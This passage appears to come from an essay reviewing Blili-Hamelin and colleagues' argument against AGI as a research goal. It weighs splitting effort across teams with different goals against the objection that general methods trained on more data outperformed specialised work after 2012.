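In the ten-team example, an even split gives 0.672, only slightly less than the best split's 0.700. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues change the problem as well as the split. The ten teams share one goal, so a second success adds nothing. If one team wants to find new antibiotics and another wants to translate rare languages, each success is valuable whether or not the other team succeeds, so there is much less reason to put most of the effort into the project most likely to succeed.

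They admit that better definitions of AGI might avoid the traps. But they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word already attracts too much hype for a careful definition to help.

A harder objection is that, after 2012, researchers who worked only on translation, image recognition or reasoning programs repeatedly lost to a general method trained on more data. Someone who wanted better translation in 2016 might have done best to fund language models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this, because a specific goal can have a general solution, and a translation team is still better placed than an AGI laboratory to judge the translations. Their argument therefore supports testing systems against particular needs more strongly than it supports dividing compute evenly.
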